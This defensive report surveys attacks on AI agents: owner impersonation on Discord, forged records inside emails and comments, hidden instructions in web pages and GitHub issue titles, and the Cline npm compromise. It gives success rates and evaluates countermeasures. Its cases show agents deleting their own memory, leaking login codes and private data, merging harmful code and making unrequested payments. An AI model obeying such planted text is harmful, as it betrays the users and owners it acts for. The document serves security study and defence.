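The attacker can also pretend to be the agent's own principal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this on the chat service Discord with an agent called Ash, whose owner was called Chris. A researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, and Ash refused and referred him to Chris. The researcher then changed his display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that his user ID, which stays the same when a display name changes, was not the owner's, and refused again.

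He then opened a new private channel under the same display name, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. Ash inferred from the name and tone that he was Chris and began to accept privileged requests. On his instructions, it deleted the files containing its memory, tool settings and character description. He could also change its name and reassign administrative access.

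Shapira and colleagues report that several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before finding this method, so the case shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. In a later case, a researcher used the same method to get Ash to send a defamatory warning about a named person to its whole mailing list.

Better authentication would have helped here, because Chris was entitled to give these instructions and the researcher only had to pass as him. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's system instructions alongside his display name. They consider this a partial remedy that works within Discord but is harder to apply across services without a common, stable identifier.

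The same mistake occurs in ordinary programs. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the software that receives messages from chat services. OpenClaw had 15 such connectors, and each implemented its own list of allowed senders. According to the paper, a recurring cause was that developers based security decisions on sender fields that users could change.

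Maiti, an executive at a healthcare technology company that runs nine OpenClaw agents, describes a more general remedy in *Caging the Agents* (2026). The software that runs the agent wraps each incoming message in an envelope that gives the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the routing details. It marks display names, quoted messages and tool output as untrusted, and the agent's instructions require the model to rely only on the envelope to identify senders.

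This improves on a display name because a sender can't edit the envelope. But the model still reads the envelope and the message as text. Maiti calls this the most brittle of his four layers of defence because it depends on the model following instructions about how to interpret its input. He reports that labelling untrusted content reduced compliance with planted instructions in his company's tests, but gives no figures. He also describes the envelope as cryptographically structured, though a model cannot verify a signature by reading it. For a command such as deleting the agent's memory, a safer design would have ordinary software compare the sender's ID with the owner's and block the command if they differ.

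### A second email inside the first

Even when the mail system correctly identifies who sent an email, the model can misread who sent it. In July 2026 Choi and colleagues named this weakness agent data injection. They divide the data in an agent's context into trusted and untrusted data. The tool or the agent's own software generates the trusted data, which includes an email's sender field, a comment's author field and the record of which tools have run. An attacker can directly or indirectly control the untrusted data, such as the body of an email.

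In ordinary prompt injection, the model treats the attacker's text as part of the instructions, *I*. In agent data injection, it treats that text as part of the trusted data. If *D_A* is the attacker's text and ‖ means "with this added", the attack succeeds when

LLM(*I*, (*D_T*, *D_U* ‖ *D_A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D_T* ‖ *D_A*, *D_U*)).

On the left, the attacker's text is in the untrusted part, where it really is, and on the right it is in the trusted part. The attack has worked if the model produces nearly the same output in both cases.

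Suppose the stranger writes an email whose body imitates the layout of a mail record, including a sender field with Priya's address. The mail system correctly records one email from the stranger, and DMARC may pass for his own domain. The mail tool also passes on one email, but the model may read it as two, the second of which appears to come from Priya. The signature on the stranger's email is still valid because it covers the whole body, including the imitation.

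Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on ChatGPT and Claude with email tools connected. When the user asked who had sent the message, the assistant named the person in the imitation record. When Claude Code was connected to Slack, a workplace chat service, an ordinary workspace member could write a message that the agent attributed to the channel's administrator.

They also measured how often models misread records when asked simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. The test set had 157 cases in two formats. One was JSON, a common text format for records with named fields. The JSON records covered emails, calendars, shared files, paper reviews and comments on code. The other format was a simplified list of the text and buttons on a web page.

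| Model | Success with JSON records | Success with web page lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The imitation punctuation did not have to be exact. With GPT-5.2, attacks on JSON records still worked 38.8 percent of the time when a dollar sign replaced the quotation mark. The overall shape of the record mattered more than the exact punctuation. Across the six models, complete imitation records succeeded in 31.3 to 43.3 percent of attempts, but fields that did not form a complete record succeeded in only 11.8 to 20.0 percent.

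The same confusion can change what an agent does. In one demonstration, a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer has suggested in a public discussion. Anyone can comment there, so the developer sensibly gives limited authority to the maintainer alone. The attacker posts a comment whose body imitates a second comment by a maintainer. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the false author and ran the attacker's command.

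These agents ask the developer for approval before they run a command. In the Claude Code demonstration, though, the model misidentified the author and wrote in the approval request that the maintainer had suggested the software. The developer therefore had to decide whether to approve the installation based on the attacker's false claim.

Choi and colleagues also made the same three coding agents merge harmful code without reading it. The description of the proposed change contained a fake tool call fetching the code and a fake result showing a harmless change. The agent treated the code as already fetched, reviewed the harmless version and merged the harmful one.

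In another demonstration, a review planted in an online shop imitated a "Read More" button but carried the identifier of the real "Buy Now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives page elements random identifiers that the attacker couldn't predict.

Choi and colleagues tested whole agents using GPT-5.2 in a simulated office environment, with 935 existing attacks that plant instructions and 108 that plant false data. The instruction attacks succeeded at most 0.7 percent of the time, and the data attacks up to 50.0 percent. A filter that looks for planted instructions detected 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the data attacks. A second defence, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, approved 94 of the 108 data attacks.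 Data attacks were hard for this check to catch because the agent was doing the job the user had asked for, using false information.

The 0.7 percent figure needs some caution. The instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark, and GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2 percent of them even with no added defence. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei and colleagues repeatedly refined the email cases to fit the workplace and the task, and GPT-5.1 completed the attacker's goal in 75.0 percent of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and the scoring differ. Still, a low score against familiar attacks is weak evidence of how a model would handle a well-prepared message from an apparent colleague.

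Random labels reduce the problem. The software adds an unpredictable suffix to each field name and tells the model to accept only fields with that suffix, which an attacker writing an email in advance can't know. The labels cut the success rate of attacks using JSON records to at most 3.0 percent when the attacker didn't know the suffix. In tests of whole agents, they cut the attack success rate only from 49.1 to 28.7 percent, because agents that processed a complete list, such as a payment history, often included the false entry anyway. Only the strictest version of CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from, stopped every data attack. With it, the agent completed 36.5 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 percent without it.

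All of these were demonstrations. The Hacker News reported in July 2026 that there was no public record of attackers using the method. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed to the researchers that the attack was valid, but Choi said his team had not heard of any shipped or planned fix.

### What a verified sender is good for

Verifying the sender helps the agent judge whether a claim is true. If Priya sends a new time for Thursday's meeting from her authenticated account, the agent has better reason to believe it than if the message came from an unknown address. The agent should still check the message against other evidence, as Sonnet 4.6 did when the treasurer's email didn't match the company's records. Verification also helps more with some claims than others, since Priya knows when her own meetings are but may be wrong about a supplier's bank details.

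Any rule that the user sets for a particular sender also requires verification. Dana might tell her agent, "When Priya emails me a new delivery date, put it in my calendar." Her rule gives Priya limited authority to instruct the agent, and authentication shows whether the rule applies to a given message. Ordinary software should check the exact address and the mail server's DMARC result, because a model that reads the sender's name from the context could be fooled by an imitated name. The software should also limit the resulting action to the calendar. If Priya forwards a date from the supplier, the agent should ask Dana whether to add it, because her rule doesn't specify whether forwarded dates count.

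If someone hijacks Priya's account, this rule lets them put a wrong date in Dana's calendar. In Barracuda's scenario, a similar rule that let an executive's mailbox change bank details would have sent $247,500 to the attackers. Before changing bank details, the finance team should call the executive on a number it already has, even when the email passes every check.

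## A web page read in a signed-in browser

An agent built into a web browser can reach every site where its user has signed in, and it reads pages that almost anyone may have written. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched such a browser, Comet, on 9 July 2025. Its assistant can read the open page and operate the browser much as a person would. Sixteen days later Brave, which makes a competing browser, told Perplexity that an attacker could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account through a comment on a public forum. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes how Brave demonstrated the attack.

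### From a comment to the mailbox

The user opened a discussion on Reddit and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment contained instructions for the assistant, hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from the user's request, and the model followed the comment's instructions with no further action from the user. It looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time login code, and read the code in Gmail, where she was already signed in. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could read them.

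Perplexity sends the one-time code as an authentication step, to check that the person signing in controls the mailbox. But the agent could read the mailbox too, so the attacker could get the code through the agent. As with EchoLeak, a stricter login would not have helped.

Comet could have prevented this attack simply by giving the model the page's text and no tools, because summarising one page requires no access to other sites. Chaikin and Sahib similarly ask whether a browser needs access to someone's email to summarise Reddit discussions. Their attack was a proof of concept, and they report no real victims.

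### An incomplete repair

Perplexity acknowledged the report on 27 July and made a first repair the same day. Brave tested the repair a day later and found it incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave then added a note to the post saying further tests had shown that Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated" this kind of attack. PPC Land's *comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying the vulnerability was fixed. Both statements could be true if the repair blocked the demonstrated attack but not close variants.

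Two months later Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, reported another way to inject instructions into Comet. Comet lets users ask about a screenshot of a page, and its assistant followed instructions in the image written in a colour too faint for people to notice. Another browser, Fellou, resisted hidden text to some extent but treated visible page text as trusted. Just asking Fellou to open a page sent the page's text to the model, and that text could override the user's request.

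PPC Land also describes a flaw that the security company LayerX reported in August 2025, in which a web address contained the commands. When a user clicked the link, Comet's assistant acted on them. A click shows that the user wanted to open the link, but somebody else wrote the address. According to PPC Land, Perplexity initially told LayerX that it saw "no security impact". In October, Perplexity's security team called malicious prompt injection "an unsolved problem across the industry".

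Perplexity knew about the general problem before it launched Comet. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned from the security firm in April 2025. The auditors built several attack pages, each of which made the assistant send the user's Gmail messages to their server when she asked for a summary. The assistant even accepted a statement on one page, written as if it came from the user, that she had authenticated and authorised the sharing of her data.

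Another page fooled the agent only because the auditors had accidentally misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent. That difference was hard to predict, which is a good reason not to rely on a model to spot attacks. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch. Brave's demonstration suggests that Perplexity had closed particular routes of attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

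### Three identities on one page

Brave's demonstration involved three identities, each resting on different evidence.

| Identity | Evidence | What the evidence shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Session cookies | The request came from a browser where she had signed in | Whether she asked for this action |
| The site | Domain name and certificate | The page came from a server that may use this domain | Who composed each part of the page |
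| The comment's author | The site's record of the account | Which account posted the comment | Who was using the account |

A certificate is a file in which a recognised authority vouches that the holder of a cryptographic key controls a domain. The browser checks the certificate before showing the page, and encryption protects the page from changes in transit. Together, these show that Reddit's servers sent the whole of a Reddit page, including the comments, but not that Reddit wrote the comments. The company's signature on Priya's forwarded email had the same limitation.

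In an example from *Prismata* (2026), Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from an online shop. The shop is honest and its domain is genuine, but Eve has planted instructions in a review on the product page. The agent follows them and leaks Alice's card details.

*Prismata* calls this cross-site prompting, after cross-site scripting. In that older attack, malicious code planted on a legitimate site runs in a visitor's browser. Sites can prevent it by encoding visitors' text so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Encoding doesn't protect an agent, because the agent reads the displayed text.

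The shop's database records which text came from reviewers, but the browser usually receives only the finished page. Software can try to work out from the layout which parts are reviews, but *Prismata* warns that attackers can manipulate this step too. For instance, an attacker can write a review that imitates part of the page, such as a button, as Choi and colleagues did.

### Why keeping sites apart does not help

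Browsers have long protected sites from each other with the same-origin policy, which stops code on a page from one origin from reading a page from another unless the second site allows it. An origin is a combination of protocol, host name and port, so Reddit and Gmail have different origins. A hostile page in one tab therefore cannot read the user's bank account in another. Even in cross-site request forgery, where a hostile page makes the browser send a request to the bank, the policy normally stops that page from reading the bank's response.

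The agent in Brave's demonstration never broke the rule:

1. It read the comment on a page that the user had opened.
2. It opened Gmail, and the browser attached her cookies as it would for her.
3. It read the login code on Gmail's own page.
4. It returned to Reddit and posted the code through Reddit's own reply form.

The login code passed from Gmail to Reddit through the model's context, which the same-origin policy does not cover. No script from Reddit read anything on Gmail. A check on the origin of the final request would also have passed, because the reply came from a Reddit page. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a study of browser agents that grant access their task did not require, cites a classification of web attacks that describes such an agent as a confused deputy.

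Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. In their test, an attacker's page displayed a second site in a frame. When the user asked for a summary, planted text instructed the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary in a form, which automatically sent it to the attacker. The attack worked on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also gave their agents the access the attack requires, but an attacker would still have to get the model to follow the injected instructions.

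The attack also requires the sensitive site to allow other pages to display it in a frame, and its cookie settings to let the user be signed in there. It can also work in the opposite direction, with an advertisement in a frame stealing data from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in several browsers the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection, but their agents could also do less.

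A ban on moving data between sites would block useful work, such as when Dana asks her agent to copy a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, found that existing agentic browsers often violated the same-origin policy, both in ordinary use and under attack. They built SOPGuard, which enforces the policy in the open-source agentic browser BrowserOS, and report that it did so without making the browser less useful or much slower. Any such tool still has to distinguish transfers the user wants from those a page has induced.

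### Planted text on the open web

Brave and Trail of Bits wrote their own attack text. Researchers at Google looked for attack text that other people had put on web pages. They searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first looked for phrases common in known injections. Most matches were harmless, often in articles about prompt injection, so a Gemini model judged whether each passage was out of place in its document. People then reviewed the results.

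Google found many pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and text meant to keep AI agents away. One site directed agents to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained instructions for the agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Google considered these attempts unsophisticated and saw few signs of the more advanced methods researchers had published.

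Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from a very low base. The scan also probably missed many injections, because the archive excludes most social media and a search for familiar phrases won't find an injection worded as an ordinary request.

Some site owners asked AI systems to add helpful context to summaries of their pages. Google counted these requests as benign, although the owners had no authority to instruct their visitors' agents.

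Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two live campaigns that the security company found. In one, a website posed as documentation for a Python software library. Text placed off-screen and structured data meant for search engines presented a $3 licence as the way to fix a programming error. The site accepted cards and cryptocurrency, and offered the same fake licence to human visitors.

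Zscaler gave a test agent browsing and payment tools with no spending limit, though no real money was at risk. It ran the agent with 26 models, and four made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, so this is a count of vulnerable models, not an attack success rate. Zscaler also told the agent to operate independently and choose its own tools, which may have made an unrequested purchase seem like part of the job.

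There is little evidence that real agents have paid. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident database, describes unauthorised payments and financial losses. Zscaler's own findings are weaker evidence of such payments. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than this site requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks.

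A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen a low price to stay within agents' usual spending limits. If so, a limit would cap the loss but not prevent the payment. Software that asked the user before paying anyone she had not named would give her a chance to stop the payment.

### False claims that give no order

The fake documentation contained an instruction to pay and a false claim that a missing licence caused the error. An agent could ignore the instruction but still buy the licence because it believed the claim and its user wanted the error fixed.

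The second campaign Zscaler examined used a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a lookalike address. The page contained hidden instructions for AI systems to rank it first in searches for DeBank, along with a false statement that it was the official site. Its structured data listed the real company's domain as the publisher. Zscaler asked the same number of models which addresses were trustworthy.

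| Material given to the model | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official site | None |
| The fake site and other web sources, without the official address | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The hidden text combined orders with false claims, so the test doesn't establish which of them misled the two models. If the attacker deleted the orders and left only the claim to be DeBank's official site, a model that refused every instruction from web pages could still send its user to the wrong site. The certificate wouldn't expose the lie either, because the attacker does control the lookalike domain. Having the official site to compare with did help in Zscaler's test.

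In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested false claims that contained no instructions. Their agent had to choose between two software packages in a public registry. In the description of its own package, one publisher made a false claim about the competing package, such as that it was no longer under development. The publisher used its own account and hid nothing. In the main test, the agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 cases.

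Adding a valid digital signature to the entry reduced this only to 69 of 72. The signature proved who had published the package, but in half of its replies the model cited it as a reason to believe the claim about the competitor. Across eight model versions, the attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and on 13 other agents it succeeded in 50.7 percent of decisions. Louck and colleagues counted a success when the agent called the installation tool with the wrong package, and did not test actual installations.

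The paper also examines 12 published defences, which check where text came from, how much it influenced the decision, or whether the action serves the user's goal. All three kinds of check can give the right answer and still let the claim through, because the text did come from a legitimate publisher, descriptions are supposed to influence the choice, and the user did want a package. Telling the model that each description was the publisher's own statement didn't stop the attack, which still worked in all 72 cases. The agent repeated the attribution and then relied on the claim anyway.

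Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has "standing" to make a claim about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but it has no standing to declare a competitor's package dead. The registry records who owns each package, so software can check standing without verifying the claim itself. When they used the check to decide which entries needed intervention, it stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices.

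Applying Louck and colleagues' check to websites would not clearly solve the DeBank case. The check allows false claims that publishers make about themselves, and "this is the official site" looks like one. Software could treat it as a claim about DeBank instead, but it would then need a reliable record of who may speak for DeBank. A package registry has such a record for its own entries, but the open web has no general equivalent. Louck and colleagues tested their method only on package registries, so its use on websites is still an untested idea.

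### Which sites an agent may use

Browser makers have begun to limit where an agent can go. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes Google's design. Shortly afterward, Bloomberg reported the launch of Chrome's "auto browse" agent (*Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

Chrome's design has two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. When the main model tries to use a new origin, a separate gating function checks whether that origin is relevant to the task. This function doesn't receive untrusted web content, so a planted comment cannot reach it directly. Chrome also doesn't show the model frames, such as advertisements, that come from unrelated origins.

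Another model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal, using a description of the action but not the page's text. A fixed rule lets the agent's model write only known public web addresses, because an address can carry private data, as it did in EchoLeak. Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites or signs in with a saved password. Before making a payment or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission or hand the step to the user.

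These limits would probably have stopped Brave's attack. A request to summarise a Reddit page gives the agent no reason to open Gmail or the user's Perplexity account, and the public reply should have required her permission. But nobody has published a test of that case. Chrome's first version also tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not yet enforce the full design's separate group of sites that the agent could read but not act on.

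Parker gives no attack success rate for these defences. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini after Google published the design and still found the preconditions for data theft between sites, but they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Anthropic published figures for its Chrome extension in August 2025. PPC Land reports that the company's safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude from 23.6 to 11.2 percent across 123 test cases. Those figures are more than a year old, and they don't isolate the effect of limits on origins.

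Origin limits protect the user least when the user's task and the attacker's text are on the same site. Alice's agent must read the shop's pages and act on them, and one of those pages contains Eve's review. The limits should stop the agent from sending Alice's card details to another site if the review tells it to. But if the review falsely says the best bow has a dangerous defect, the agent may order a different one. The shop is on the approved list and the purchase fits Alice's request, so she may well confirm it.

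## A repository comment read during a maintainer's run

GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, records which account posted each piece of text. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) in a public project, comment on one, or propose a code change, called a pull request. A project's maintainers can set up workflows, which are programs that GitHub runs automatically when something happens in the project, and GitHub records what started each run. When a workflow includes an AI agent, software can therefore look up both the account that started the run and the account that posted the text the agent reads. These accounts can belong to different people, so checking who started the run doesn't establish who posted the text.

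### An issue title at Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that ran Anthropic's Claude Code to sort each new issue and write a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an outsider could take over Claude Code in this workflow through an issue's title, and published the details in *Clinejection* (2026).

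The outsider started the run by opening an issue, which triggered the workflow without a maintainer's approval. The Claude Code action (a ready-made workflow component) has a setting that lists which people without write access to the project may trigger it. Cline had set this to an asterisk, which admits everyone, so every GitHub account passed the permission check.

The workflow copied the issue's title and the username of the outsider who wrote it into the model's prompt, but no software used the username to decide what the agent could do. The agent could run shell commands, so it could run any program on the temporary machine that GitHub provided.

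In his title, Khan claimed that the agent needed to install a helper tool before continuing. The install address named Cline's own repository, but an address of that form can lead to code in an outsider's copy of the project. In Khan's tests on a mirror of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package every time, though he doesn't give the number of attempts. The package contained a script that ran during installation, before the model could inspect it.

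### From the issue to a published package

The run's own GitHub token could edit issues but only read the code. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's account of the incident, explains how an attacker could still reach the credentials for publishing new versions.

1. The attacker's code fills the project's cache, a store of files that its workflows share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub then deletes older entries.
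2. The code saves its own files under the names that the nightly release workflow will look for.
3. The nightly workflow starts on schedule, loads those files and runs the attacker's code.
4. That workflow holds the publication credentials, so the attacker's code can copy them.

The nightly workflow had the same weakness as the triage workflow, except that the outsider supplied files instead of text. Cline's schedule started the run, but the name of a cache entry did not show who had written it. The stolen credentials also worked for normal releases, because npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line tool, ties its tokens to a package, and Cline used the same package for nightly and normal versions.

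Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline before publishing on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was a new command that installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, on the user's computer.

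This person probably got in through an issue title, but this is unproven. Khan reproduced only the first step, in which the agent runs the command. He also saw signs of a poisoned cache in Cline's nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the triage workflow the most obvious way in. Rizwan describes what an attacker could have done through that workflow but doesn't identify an issue that was used to do it. A newsletter, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, attributes the attack to an account called glthub-actions, which it says had found Khan's proof of concept before he published his findings. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible.

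The number of developers' computers that installed the bad version is also unknown. The version was available for about eight hours. Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* gives the figure as machines, but the security company StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads. One person can download a package more than once, and automated build systems download packages too. Rizwan gives no count.

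Whoever held the token could have published something much worse than OpenClaw, but Rizwan considers the harm to users low. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs also told The Hacker News that the harm was low, on the grounds that OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not set up or start its background service. StepSecurity disagrees about the service, saying that it installs itself and survives a restart.

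### A run that the account owner started

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in which the victim started the task. The company's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) concerns GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link AI assistants to other services. The connector lets an assistant work with a user's repositories, including private ones.

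The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones. The owner asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues in the public repository. One issue, which any GitHub user could have posted, contained instructions for the agent. The agent read the private repositories and copied information from them into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could see it. The information included the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

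Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

| | Cline's triage workflow | GitHub connector |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the run? | An outsider, by opening an issue | The account owner, by making a request |
| Who wrote the planted text? | The same outsider | Somebody else, in a public issue |
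| Whose access did the agent use? | The project's | The owner's |
| Would it have helped to let only people with write access start a run? | Yes | No, because the owner has write access |

The stricter trigger check would have worked at Cline only because the person who started the run had also written the issue title. If a maintainer had started the same agent on the outsider's issue, the maintainer would have passed the check and the agent would have read the same title.

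Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule its own product can enforce. The rule doesn't depend on who started the task or who wrote the issue. It would have stopped this leak, but it would also block a developer's request to copy a fix from one of her repositories to another.

### Checking who started the run

Few ready-made AI components for GitHub workflows, called actions, include settings to check who starts them. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 1,033 actions and found such settings in 21. Among the ten most widely used, only Anthropic's Claude Code action and OpenAI's Codex action had them. Google's action for Gemini CLI did not, so maintainers who use it have to write the check into the workflow themselves.

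It is also easy to permit too many users. OpenAI's Codex repository had a workflow that labelled new issues, and its list of permitted users was an asterisk, as at Cline, which let anyone trigger it. Wang and colleagues then used software to trace how outsiders' text moved through 13,392 workflows. They confirmed 496 cases in which such text could influence an agent, or a script that used the agent's output, without an effective check.

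The asterisk can be a reasonable choice, because a triage agent is there to read issues filed by strangers. But maintainers who use the asterisk need other safeguards, because the trigger check no longer blocks anyone.

### Checking who wrote the text

GitHub gives each issue and comment an author association, which records whether the author is an owner, a member, a collaborator, a past contributor or someone with no connection to the project. A workflow can check this association before it passes the text to a model.

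Suppose Lena maintains a small software library. She comments "please fix this" under a stranger's issue, and her comment starts her coding agent. GitHub records Lena as the author of the comment and the person who started the run, but the workflow then loads the whole thread, including the stranger's issue. To be useful, the author check has to cover every passage the workflow loads.

Such a thread might contain text that GitHub hides from human readers but delivers to agents. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for such text and found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project was running, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields. The search excluded visible text, so it would have missed a title like Khan's.

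Of the 43 attacks, 34 were still online and unchanged on 10 November 2026. Maintainers had closed some of the issues containing them, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. A maintainer who asks an agent to look through old bug reports could still expose it to these attacks.

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest, followed 8, and the other four models followed none. Each model gave only one response per attack, so these results are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. When the researchers removed all hidden comments, Luna followed none of the attacks.

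Removing every hidden comment would also break things that projects rely on. Of the 2,281 hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo identified as written for AI, 1,519 were a project's messages to its own agents. Forty-seven of these recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can type the same words, so Nakibly and Babo recommend that software check which account posted such a message before acting on it. They did not examine whether projects already do this, and they found no attack that copied a message format used by a project.

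They also recommend filtering hidden text by author, keeping text from the project's members and bots and removing text from outsiders. Ordinary software should do this before the model reads the thread, because a forged maintainer's name inside a comment can mislead the model.

Even GitHub's record identifies only the account that posted the text. When a contributor opens a pull request, GitHub may fill it with the project's template, so the project's words appear under the contributor's name. This was common enough to distort the search. In 60 percent of the 13,141 items that the AI classifiers had kept, the only hidden text came from templates.

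The opposite error is more dangerous. In one project, a chat bot filed its users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent implement them. One request contained hidden instructions to award the requester a million points and keep this secret during review. A filter that trusted issues filed by the project's own bot would have let this request through.

### A comment edited after approval

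Lena could require a maintainer's approval before her agent works on a stranger's comment. In this invented case, the agent is busy on Monday, so the approved run waits until Tuesday.

| Time | What happens | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 16:00 | Oskar, an outsider, describes a bug in how the library handles dates | Comment 812, by Oskar |
| Monday, 17:00 | Lena reads the comment and approves a run | Approval by Lena for comment 812 |
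| Tuesday, 08:00 | Oskar edits the comment to ask for the build machine's credentials in the fix | Comment 812, by Oskar, edited |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The run starts and loads comment 812 | Run approved by Lena |

Lena is a maintainer, her approval is genuine, and it names the right comment. But the comment's text changed after she approved it, while its number stayed the same, so her approval now applies to a request she has never seen. Checking the author again on Tuesday doesn't catch the change, because Oskar is the author on both days.

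The software should apply Lena's approval only to the exact text she approved. It can check this with a hash, a short value calculated from a text that in practice changes whenever the text does. If *M* is Monday's text, *T* is Tuesday's text and *H* is the hash function, the software stores *H*(*M*) with Lena's approval and starts the run only if *H*(*T*) = *H*(*M*). Here the values differ, so the software prompts Lena to review the new text.

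The agent must then receive the same copy that the software checked. If the agent can fetch the comment again during the run, Oskar can edit it after the check passes. It is simpler to save Monday's text when Lena approves it, give the agent that copy, and block access to the live thread. This also keeps out new comments that nobody has approved.

Code approvals can avoid this problem because Git, the system that tracks changes to the code, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents. If Lena approves one version, her approval doesn't extend to a later one, though it might if she approved the pull request as a whole.

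A matching hash shows that the text hasn't changed, but not that Lena saw all of it. If Oskar had hidden his request in the comment on Monday, she would have approved it without seeing it, and the hashes would still have matched on Tuesday. The approval screen therefore needs to show the raw text the agent will receive.

Lena also needs to be clear about what she is approving. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents that start without approval. It notes that withholding approval blocks those attacks, but granting it exposes the agent to them again. If Lena approves a run to fix the date bug, the agent may use Oskar's description to find the bug, but her approval doesn't make every sentence in his comment an instruction.

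### Limiting what the run can do

Other safeguards reduce the damage without identifying anyone. Isbarov and colleagues tested several of them in real GitHub workflows, running nine attacks that arrived through pull requests and five ordinary review tasks, five times each. The table also includes two checks on the start of a run, which they did not measure in this comparison.

| Safeguard | What it tests | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
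|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| List of users who may start a run | The trigger | Not measured | Not measured |
| Maintainer's approval of each run | The trigger, through the person approving | Not measured | Not measured |
| Filter on the author's association | The author | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| No GitHub token left in the working files | Neither | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
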